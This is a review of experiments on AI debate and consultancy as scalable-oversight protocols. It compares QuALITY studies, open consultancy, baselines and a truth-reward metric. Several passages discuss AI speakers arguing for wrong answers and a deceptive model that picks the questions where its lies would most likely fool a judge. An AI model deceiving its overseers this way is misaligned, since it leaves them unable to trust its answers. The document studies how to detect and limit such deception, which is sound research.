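Two earlier New York University studies with human judges held the evidence fixed and varied the arguments. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for one of two answers to a QuALITY question in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets of the text. Online workers then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. All of them could open the passage. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some also saw both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the worker to its place in the passage.

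Snippets raised accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. On questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. In two other groups of questions, where the researchers had picked the wrong answer differently, snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 and 9.8 points, and adding arguments then lowered it by 2.8 and 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues reported that the arguments had no clear effect. They suspected that the format might be at fault, because the two writers had worked independently and had not responded to each other.

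Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that suspicion in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers to rebut each of the existing arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges without arguments were correct 74.8% of the time. Judges with arguments were correct 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the rebuttals, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers paid judges to abstain unless they were quite sure, both groups gave 4.9 correct verdicts for every incorrect one. The rebuttals weren't obviously bad. On a sample of questions, the researchers rated them above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

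A year later, Michael and colleagues got a clearly positive result on the same dataset, and Khan and colleagues later did too. These results do not contradict each other because the designs differ in so many ways.

| Experiment with human judges | Judge's access to the story | Debate compared with | What the speakers wrote | Judge could ask questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | Snippets without arguments | One short argument per answer, with snippets | No | No gain |
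| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | Snippets without arguments | The same, plus a rebuttal of each argument | No | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | None | Single consultancy | Up to 750 characters a turn per debater, until the judge stopped | Yes | 84% against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Single consultancy | Up to 900 words in all | In half of the protocols | 88% against 78% |

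The comparison conditions may be the most important difference. The 2022 judges had snippets for both answers in both conditions, so the contrast measured what arguments added to evidence. For the later judges, the comparison was between evidence for one answer and evidence for both, so the information changed as well as the arguments. All four rows are what one would expect if judges benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers and little from the arguments. The quotation-only result from Khan and colleagues also fits this explanation, although it came from a language-model judge.

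But the other columns allow different explanations. The 2022 judges could search the story, so they were more accurate without help and had less to gain from it. They also had a time limit, and in the single-turn study 21 of the 91 workers who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them. The debaters in the 2023 study had competitive debating experience, received feedback after each debate, and could answer the judge's questions. Any of these might have made the arguments more useful. Interaction is perhaps the least likely explanation, since Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

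Length is particularly hard to interpret in the 2023 study. Debates were only 68% as long as consultancies and contained 61% as much quoted text, yet judges were ten points more accurate in debates. This counts heavily against the idea that debate won by supplying more evidence, though it may still have supplied better evidence. But the judges decided when to stop, so length was partly a result of the protocol. A judge stops early after reading a decisive quotation and keeps asking questions when they suspect that a consultant is hiding something. Restricting the analysis to sessions of equal length would not help, because it would compare unusually difficult debates with unusually easy consultancies. Fixing the number of rounds in advance would give a clean comparison.

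A better experiment would use one set of debates and one pool of judges. It would vary the judge's access to the story (none, five minutes or unlimited) and, separately, whether the judge sees the snippets alone or with the arguments. If arguments help only when the judge can't read the story, they probably help by supplying information. The pilot for the 2022 two-turn study was similar. Judges saw snippets, with or without arguments, and answered before and after they could open the passage. But the researchers used the pilot mainly to select good judges and set a time limit, and judges could always open the passage only after trying the question twice.

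### The same protocols with nothing hidden

Another way to test whether extra information explains a protocol's success is to use tasks that hide nothing from the judge. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues included tasks with and without hidden information, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets and about five million calls to language models.

Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge that the speakers could read. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of the graduate-level science test GPQA in which the text was an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing: the ordinary version of GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, school mathematics problems, logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The ninth, MMMU, used college-level questions with images, which the judge could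 also see.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four. Two of the six protocols were consultancy and debate with assigned answers, and two let a speaker choose which answer to defend. In the other two, the judge answered alone, with the article in one and without it in the other. Only the hidden-text tasks had an article, so only they have the ceiling that the gap formula requires.

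With assigned answers, debate compared with an unaided judge as follows.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate closed part of the gap between having no help and reading the article for three of the four judges. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions, and its results with debate and with no help did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

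Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the middle two of the four judges, for which they saw a small benefit from debate or none. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no less able than the debaters. Even the one positive result is weak evidence. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one test would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

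Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but that may not show that it helps with more than hidden facts. Each speaker had up to 150 words a turn in both protocols, so a three-round debate could contain twice as much argument as a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also thought consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat. They said a significant lead over the unaided judge would be strong evidence for debate, and they did not find one on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

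The two versions of GPQA come close to isolating the effect of hidden information, because their questions come from the same test. But giving the speakers an expert explanation makes them much better at physics, in addition to giving them information the judge lacks. A third version, in which the judge also reads the explanation, would help separate these effects. If the judge still did better with debate than with the explanation alone, hidden information could not be the reason.

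Judges also made a different kind of error on tasks where they could see all the information. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly after a debate. In 11 of them the judge had made a mistake in logic, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. More quotations would not have helped, because the judge already had the information it needed.

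Both 2024 studies used models that are now well out of date, but later work has refined their findings without reversing them. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic could help a judge who had all the information, provided the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues found gains with people but few with weaker models. Both results count against the strongest form of the information explanation, that debate only delivers quotations, but they do not show how much of the earlier QuALITY gains came from argument.

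Researchers have continued to use hidden passages. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used them for QuALITY debates, on the grounds that a judge who sees only the transcript must decide on the quality of the arguments alone. That is true only if "arguments" is read broadly, because when debaters can quote the passage, a judge may respond to a well-chosen quotation and ignore the reasoning around it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) noted how much earlier work had relied on hidden information and included experiments with tool use as another way to create a capability gap. Tool use has a similar problem, because a speaker who reports the output of a calculator or program gives the judge a fact as well as an argument.

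### Who chooses the quotations

Comparing quotations alone with a full debate shows what the prose adds, but not whether opposing speakers are needed to find the quotations. To test that, the experimenter needs a neutral selector, such as a model that reads the story, the question and both answers, and picks useful passages without defending either answer.

In an invented example, a judge's accuracy is 50% unaided, 70% with a neutral model's quotations, 80% with quotations from two opposed debaters, 76% with the full debate and 92% with the whole story. The full debate recovers 26 of the 42 points between the unaided and whole-story conditions, or 62%, much as in the real experiment. The neutral model's quotations alone recover 48%. Having opposed debaters choose the quotations adds ten points, but including the debaters' prose lowers accuracy by four. An experiment with only the unaided,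 debate and whole-story conditions would show only the total gain of 26 points.

None of the QuALITY debate experiments described above included a neutral selector. A strong model can probably identify the right answer, and could reveal it by choosing more or better passages that support it. Requiring an equal number of words for each answer would limit this. The selector should also have the same total allowance as the debaters. Duplicate quotations shouldn't count twice, since Khan and colleagues found that debaters often wasted later rounds by repeating earlier ones.

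Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, trained models to select the sentences from a passage that would best convince a question-answering model of a given answer. People could answer questions correctly from about 20% of the passage. So selecting sentences can help a judge even when the selector is trying to persuade and writes no argument of its own.

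The closest tests of neutral evidence come from fact-checking. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge claims using either retrieved passages or explanations written by a language model. A single explanation made people rely on the model too much. Explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance, making people more accurate when the single explanation was wrong but less accurate when it was right (73%, down from 87%). Overall, two-sided explanations were not significantly better than the retrieved passages.

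Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested ten forms of assistance, including different combinations of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. An AI rater judged most of the 1,918 sentences taken from answers by Google's Gemini model and left people the 280 on which it was least confident. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to trust it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The combined system was 91.3% accurate on the full set when people had this evidence, up from 89.3% when they worked unaided.

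These results match the quotation-only result on QuALITY, where prose also made the judge easier to mislead. They are only indirect evidence about debate, because the raters could search the web and no opponent challenged the AI's reasoning. The evidence also stopped helping as the raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. Quotations could likewise stop helping during an oversight experiment that uses the same judges for months.

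Researchers have run the quotation-only and arguments-only conditions in a debate experiment, but with one language model as the judge. They have tested neutral evidence with people, but not in debates. Several studies have equalised transcript length, but none of the debate studies covered here fixed the amount of quoted evidence for each answer. A single experiment could combine all of these, with human judges and a current model as the speaker. It would not be especially expensive, since the conditions can reuse the same stories and many of the same quotations.

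### What the judge knew beforehand

Researchers can measure the floor with a separate group of unaided judges, as in the 2024 studies, or with the same judges before they read anything, as Michael and colleagues did. In 91% of their debates, the judge's starting probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%. Judges therefore had almost no idea of the answer without seeing the story, so prior knowledge can't explain their 84% accuracy.

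Asking judges for a verdict before the debate matters more when they already know something about the question. If 78% of verdicts are correct before a debate and 80% are correct after it, the debate contributed very little. Using the same judges for both figures also prevents a well-informed group from making one protocol look better than another.

The earlier answers also reveal errors that an average would hide. Let p be the share of judges who are right at the start, c the share of the wrong ones whom the protocol corrects, and m the share of the right ones whom it misleads. Then

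accuracy afterwards = p + (1 − p)c − pm

If half of the judges start out right, a protocol that corrects 40% of the judges who were wrong and misleads 10% of those who were right raises accuracy to 65%. A protocol that corrects 80% and misleads 50% also raises it to 65%, but is much more dangerous because it talks half of the judges who were right out of the correct answer.

This breakdown is only useful if the first answers are real beliefs. On QuALITY they are mostly guesses, and a judge who moves from a wrong guess to the right answer has not overcome a misconception. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about Covid and climate change, on which people often have settled views, and analysed accuracy by judges' prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half their judges to start with a correct general belief and half with a mistaken one.

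Asking for an unaided answer first can change a judge's final answer, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. An experimenter can measure this effect by skipping the first question for a random half of the judges. With a language model, the experimenter can easily avoid the problem by asking for the unaided answer in a separate conversation.

Neither kind of floor fully rules out prior knowledge when the judge is a language model. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain and may well be in the model's training data. A judge that can't recall a story from the question alone might still recognise it from a distinctive quotation and remember how it ends. Its unaided accuracy would be 50%, and the experimenter would credit the debaters with knowledge that the judge already had. Using stories written after the model was trained would prevent this.

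## Choosing a fair one-sided baseline

These experiments measure the benefit of debate by comparing it with another condition, so a weaker baseline makes debate look better. The usual baseline, single consultancy, requires the consultant to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Few real advisers are wrong that often, and some critics would let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

### How often the consultant is right

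A judge who hears one speaker can be correct in two ways, by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one. If the consultant defends the right answer on a share q of the questions, then

accuracy = q × P(accept, given a right answer) + (1 − q) × P(reject, given a wrong answer)

Single consultancy sets q, the probability that the consultant argues for the right answer, at one half. Accuracy is then the plain average of the judge's probability of accepting a right answer and probability of rejecting a wrong one. A judge who always agrees with the consultant accepts every answer, right or wrong, and scores (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50%. If the consultant were right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80% without checking anything.

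The value of q also matters when the judge can partly tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is 65% when q is 0.5 and 80% when q is 0.8. A debate with 75% accuracy would beat this baseline by ten points at the lower q and lose by five at the higher one, although neither the debate nor the judge has changed. When q is 0.8, the judge rejects eight wrong answers and eight right ones in every hundred questions, so it is no more accurate than if it accepted every answer.

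### The experiment that introduced consultancy

In 2023, Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. Ordinary RLHF might teach a model to mislead people only occasionally and in ways that are hard to spot, but random assignment let them study that behaviour before it became common.

Judges were right 84% of the time in 154 debates between people and 74% of the time in 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as the speaker, debate had no such lead, and judges were right 78% of the time in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies. When a human consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time, so the 74% average implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. GPT-4 consultancies showed the opposite pattern, with judges right 74% of the time when the consultant was honest and 87% when it was not. Michael and colleagues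 suggest that a clumsy lie exposes a dishonest consultant, while judges always have some doubt about an honest one.

These results depend on q. By the formula, if the human consultants had been right 80% of the time and judges had accepted and rejected answers at the same rates, accuracy in consultancy would have been about 82%. Debate's lead would have shrunk from ten points to two. The same change would have lowered accuracy with GPT-4 consultants from 80% to about 77%, because judges rejected GPT-4's wrong answers more often than they accepted its right ones. These figures are rough because judges who knew that consultants were usually right would have trusted them more.

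Timing may also have affected the gap, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Their partial controls supported the main result.

Accuracy may even overstate how well human consultancy worked. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who answered 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debate and −1.24 in human consultancy. Consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by answering 50% immediately.

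### Consultants and prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has a larger sample and judges who were easier to mislead. Its researchers recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on Covid and half of whom doubted it. GPT-4o argued about 121 factual claims, either as two debaters or as a single consultant with an assigned position. Judges could question the speakers in both conditions, and each condition had 448 sessions.

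Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% during debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% during consultancy. The improvement during debate accounts for about seven points of the ten-point gap in final accuracy. The remaining three points come from the decline during consultancy and the lower starting accuracy in that condition.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
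| Right, and the judge already agreed | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Right, and the judge disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, and the judge already agreed | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Wrong, and the judge disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

Combining the rows shows that judges accepted about 84% of right answers but rejected only about 37% of wrong ones. If the consultant were right 80% of the time, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 75%, higher than debate's 70.1%. Whether debate beats consultancy therefore depends on how often the consultant is right.

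Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics, a lead that was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Much of the difference comes from the harm done by consultants who argued for the wrong answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct initial answer in 22.9% of their consultancies but only 8.6% of their debates.

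Carro and colleagues found no overall advantage for debate over consultancy when language models were the judges, but the average again combined opposite effects. Among judges that started with a correct general belief, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% in debate and fell from 92% to 75% in consultancy. Among judges that started with a mistaken belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% in debate and rose from 11% to 21% in consultancy. In this experiment, debate mostly left judges where they began, while a lone consultant could move them in either direction. Whether debate outperforms consultancy in such a comparison therefore depends on how many judges start with correct beliefs.

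### Letting the consultant choose

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed a more demanding baseline. An untrusted expert picks an answer and justifies it. In training, its reward is the probability that a non-expert judge then assigns to that answer. After training, the expert's choice is the final answer, without a judge.

Roger argues that rewarding persuasion forces even a deceptive expert to tell the truth wherever the truth is easier to argue. Let a be the judge's score for the best argument for the right answer, and b its score for the best argument for the wrong one. An expert who knows both scores and wants the higher reward picks the right answer whenever a > b, which is the same condition under which ensembled consultancy succeeds.

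Roger also described cases in which open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the right answer is slightly easier to argue on average, but how persuasive any particular argument is depends mostly on luck. A debate compares two arguments once, so it reaches the right answer only a little more than half the time. In open consultancy, the expert can't predict the luck, so its best policy is to defend the right answer every time.

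In another case, the judge reads only Spanish and the expert doesn't know this. Few of the quotations are in Spanish, so the judge has to guess in most debates. The expert still does best by always defending the right answer, in case the judge can read the quotations this time. In the last case, finding the answer takes a long calculation. An expert who is free to choose a side can calculate first and defend the result, but an assigned debater would find that the calculation supports the other side half the time.

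Roger gave a 70% probability that a consultant trained this way would beat both single consultancy and debate on QuALITY, and a 50% probability that it would do so on the science questions in GPQA if it reasoned before choosing. None of the QuALITY experiments described above tested the QuALITY prediction, because none trained a consultant that could choose its answer.

### The objections

In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers who had used consultancy as a baseline defended random assignment, saying they had never meant anyone to rely on such a consultant in practice. If a model is already right 90% of the time, an overseer can reach 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room to see whether supervision helps. Starting every protocol from 50% makes it easier to compare how much information each one adds.

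The same researcher also argued that free choice is not unique to consultancy, since a model trained to win debates would learn to pick the answer most likely to win. The researcher concluded that open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted this and agreed that single consultancy was useful as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 persuasion study, made a more basic objection in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, disputing that an argument is equally convincing whatever the protocol and judge. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and, on another occasion, one that it is irrational. Someone who sees both in a debate has to choose, and comparing them may expose the flaw. So a may be no higher than b in consultancy even if the right answer would win a debate.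 Where b is higher, Khan argued, single consultancy is safer because an open consultant that wants to deceive will do so every time.

Suppose that on 60% of questions the judge believes the right consultant and rejects the wrong one, and on the other 40% it believes both but finds the wrong one more convincing. Single consultancy scores 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%. An open consultant trained purely to convince is right on only 60% of the questions. For cases like this, Roger proposes that the overseer identify the questions on which the judge has no useful signal and not consult the expert about them. That is reasonable if the overseer can recognise such questions, but doing so may be hard when the expert knows much more than the judge.

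Roger also conceded that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, in large part because arguments often need to interact. The remaining disagreement was about when and on which tasks this starts to matter, which only an experiment can settle.

### Open roles on nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues included open consultancy in their 2024 study and added a protocol they called open debate. Neither required new transcripts. They had already run every consultancy question twice, once for each answer. For open consultancy, they kept the run whose answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. For open debate, they kept all the debates and labelled the speaker who defended that answer as the protagonist.

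Going from assigned to open roles changes the consultancy baseline but not debate's score. Labelling a speaker doesn't change the judge's verdict, so open debate is as accurate as ordinary debate, apart from a few invalid answers. Open consultancy differs from single consultancy because the selection discards half the runs, mostly those in which the consultant was wrong. The selected consultant was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

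The stronger baseline removed the lead debate had when answers were assigned. Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal with the strongest judge, but weaker judges did worse with debate.

Roger suggested to the team that weak judges would do better if they simply trusted the consultant, which led the team to find a bug. They had selected the consultant's answer using the weak judge's preference instead of the stronger model's. After the correction, open consultancy with weak judges was about as accurate as the strong model answering directly, and more accurate than open debate. Roger still wanted a different experiment, because these consultants had only followed a prompt. Training a consultant to be as convincing as possible would show whether it learned to defend answers it believed to be false.

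The main argument for debate in these results is that judges endorsed fewer of the model's wrong answers, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Judges of open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate they did somewhat worse when the protagonist was right but much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues care most about the cases where the model is wrong, because a judge who endorses its mistakes would reinforce them in training. So a protocol could be worth using even if it lowered overall accuracy by a few points. But judges in debate may have done better on wrong answers partly because they were less willing to agree in general, which would also explain why they did worse on right ones.

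Judges also rejected fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen the answer than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder. The estimates above for a consultant who is right 80% of the time use the same rejection rate for both kinds of wrong answer, so they may be too high.

### Matching the baseline to the purpose

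A developer deciding how to supervise a model wants to know whether debate beats the best practical alternative. The alternative is usually a single model that chooses its own answer, as in the everyday case from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The baseline for this purpose should let the consultant choose which answer to defend, and the experimenter should also report the score the judge would get by accepting every answer the consultant gives.

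A researcher may instead want to isolate the effect of an opponent under worst-case conditions, which requires many sessions where the speaker tries to mislead the judge. With random assignment, this happens in half of all sessions, compared with 12% for a consultant who is right on 88% of questions. Random assignment also prevents the judge from doing well by trusting the speaker.

But random lying is not really the worst case, because a deceptive model would choose the questions on which its lie was most likely to succeed. A coin flip makes the consultant defend some answers that a competent liar would avoid. A model trained to be honest may also lie badly, as GPT-4 seems to have done in 2023. Single consultancy therefore tests a judge against frequent deception, which may be easier to resist than skilful deception.

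A one-sided baseline should get its answers in the same way as the protocol it is meant to test, so isolating a cause doesn't always require random assignment. In proposer-critic debate, one model chooses an answer and a second model agrees or disagrees with it. Removing the critic leaves open consultancy, which therefore differs from the debate by one feature. Elasky and colleagues call open consultancy cleaner because the speaker doesn't have to defend something false. For a debate with assigned answers, a consultant with an assigned answer is the closer match.

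| Baseline | How the answer is chosen | Accuracy of a judge who always agrees | What a lead over it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | At random | 50% | The protocol helps when the speaker is often wrong |
| Open consultancy, prompted | By what the model thinks is right | The model's own accuracy | The protocol beats ordinary advice |
| Open consultancy, trained to convince | By what the model expects the judge to believe | The share of questions on which it chooses correctly | The protocol beats training a single speaker |

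### Human judges with a mostly reliable adviser

A judge who knows that an AI is usually right has a reason to trust it, but single consultancy removes that reason. *Confirmation bias* examined this situation in two experiments and a reanalysis of earlier data.

Bowman and colleagues had found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed this result by looking at the length of the conversations. On factual questions, people took 4.5 turns on average when they ended up correct and 5.6 when they did not, and they did best when they never consulted the model. People could produce this pattern by answering when they know the answer and deferring to the model when they don't. That strategy raises accuracy without any checking of the model's claims, and it stops working once the model can correctly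 answer every question the person can. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where people could not have known the answers beforehand.

The first experiment used questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would know little about the topics. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions after a conversation with GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four when asked directly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group was 73% accurate and the other 69%, so the arguments had no significant effect overall, and both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by copying the model. In an exploratory analysis in the extended version, the arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong. This resembles the open-debate result, except that accuracy did not fall on the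 questions that the model got right.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). Experts reviewed the lists for questions that GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

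In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many took the lack of contrary evidence they found as support for the answer. One participant who found nothing disputing a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A separate group of ten people did the same research without AI help. They averaged 73%, and two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer lowered the others' scores. Still, the result suggests that a study of AI advice needs an unaided condition in which people have the same time and tools.

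When *Confirmation bias* appeared, its researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. Elasky and colleagues have since found a protocol that outperforms it, but their judges were language models. The two interventions in *Confirmation bias* were also much simpler than a full debate. Its experiments are therefore stronger evidence that open consultancy is hard to beat than that debate would fail to beat it.

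In most debate experiments, the judges don't know which answer the model would have given by itself, but overseers in practice often will know or guess. An experimenter could test whether this matters by showing a random half of the judges the model's own answer before the debate begins. If debate's advantage disappears in that half, the protocol may depend on judges not knowing the model's answer.

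### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

All of these baselines require a decision about how often the consultant lies. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that avoids it. Their agent score difference compares the rewards that a speaker would get for arguing each answer:

agent score difference = log a − log b

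Here a and b are again the judge's scores for speakers defending the right and wrong answers, respectively. A positive result means the protocol rewards truth more than falsehood. In their example, a is 0.8 and b is 0.6, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under single consultancy, this judge would believe both speakers and be 50% accurate. Judged by accuracy alone, the protocol would appear to have failed, although it would still give a model a reason to tell the truth.

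The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always fully believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge's accuracy would also be above 90%. But a liar would get the same reward as an honest speaker, because a and b both equal 1 and the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The high accuracy comes entirely from the model's existing honesty, which the protocol would do nothing to preserve.

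In a debate where identical speakers write at the same time, swapping their positions gives the judge the same transcript, so b = 1 − a. The agent score difference then depends only on how strongly the judge favours the right answer. Accuracy and the agent score difference differ mainly for one-sided protocols, where the judge's two scores come from separate readings.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as speakers, some of which had a calculator. They used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values, which makes 2 the best possible score. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, an unaided judge scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy with questions scored only 0.28 to 0.37, and the team concluded that asking questions had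 made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants' prompt also told them that the truth of their answer did not matter, while the debaters and the speakers who wrote single arguments shared a different prompt. Questioning may therefore not explain the whole drop.

The logarithmic formula has its own weakness, which is that it depends on the ratio of a to b. A judge who gives the right answer 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01 gets a difference of 0.69, more than twice that of the judge in the first example, despite having little confidence in either answer. An average can also be positive when the protocol rewards lying on a minority of questions, and only those questions might matter to a deceptive model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work look at the worst cases. The measure also assumes that a model told to lie does so as skillfully as a truly deceptive one would.

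Experimenters don't have to commit to one baseline in advance. If they run a consultant for both answers to every question, and separately record which answer the model prefers, they can calculate the results for single consultancy, prompted open consultancy, simple deference and the agent score difference from the same transcripts. Judges need the same instructions about the speaker's reliability in every run. A judge who knows that the consultant chose its own answer may trust it more, but testing that effect requires new verdicts. Roger's strongest baseline also requires a newly trained consultant.

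## Testing whether rebuttals matter

A debater's second speech answers the opponent and also gives the judge more to read. To test whether refutation helps, an experimenter has to compare that speech with one that doesn't respond to the opponent but is otherwise the same. In the debate about Pashkov, the most effective reply was that the conversation the opponent had quoted took place before the arrests. A speaker who had never seen that quotation could have described the order of events, but would have had no particular reason to.

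### Ways to remove the reply

The easiest method is an openings-only condition, in which the experimenter cuts every transcript after the first statements and asks the judge for a new verdict. This removes the replies, but also any new evidence in the later speeches and a speaker's chance to repair a weak opening. A fall in accuracy could come from any of these losses. If accuracy stays the same, the replies may have had no effect, or something else in the later speeches, such as confident repetition, may have cancelled out their benefit.

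Alternatively, both sides can write a second speech without seeing the other's first one, as the consultants did in the double consultancy run by Arnesen and colleagues. The judge then reads as many speeches as in a debate. But a speaker with nothing to answer may run out of material. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speeches repeated quotations from their first. If debate beats this condition, the reason could be that debaters refuted each other's arguments, or only that reading the opponent gave them something new to say. Blind speakers can also guess the opponent's case and attack it in advance, so this condition can still include some refutation.

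An experimenter can also let the speakers read each other's openings but tell them to use the second speech to argue further for their own answer, at the same length as a rebuttal. This holds constant the amount of text and what the speakers know about the other side. But speakers can still refute each other through the quotations they choose. They may also ignore the instruction, so someone has to check what they wrote.

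Suppose a judge is 74% accurate after the openings, 77% after openings and further argument, and 78% after openings and rebuttals. Researchers who tested only the first and last conditions would attribute all four points of improvement to the rebuttals, although three of them come from having a second speech of any kind.

A stricter test would mismatch the replies with the openings. Each side writes two different openings, the opponent answers one of them, and the judge reads the other. The reply keeps its length, tone and evidence and still attacks the rival answer, but it no longer addresses the specific claims the judge reads. Both sides need mismatched replies, because a speaker who seems to be answering things nobody said may look dishonest. None of the debate studies covered here has tried this.

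### Earlier tests of extra turns

Extra turns have made little difference on hidden-passage tasks. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge was equally accurate after two-turn debates and after one-turn debates, which contain no replies. They noted that Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues (2024) had also seen no benefit from additional rounds. The human judges in the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues (2022) did no better with rebuttals either.

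The one-turn comparison doesn't isolate the replies, though, because Arnesen and colleagues also trained a separate model for it.

Their transcripts suggest one reason why the replies had so little effect. In the debate about the travelling family, the debaters use their second speeches to dismiss each other's cases, one as a "misinterpretation of Grampa's words" and the other as a "misinterpretation of Reba's words". A debater can make this kind of reply whichever answer is right, so it does little to help the judge choose. This result may not hold for replies that contain a checkable fact.

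### The 2026 experiment with nothing hidden

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested an openings-only condition on tasks where the judge could see the whole problem and the whole proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems, for which hidden tests check whether a program is right. They also used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and produce a new grid exactly.

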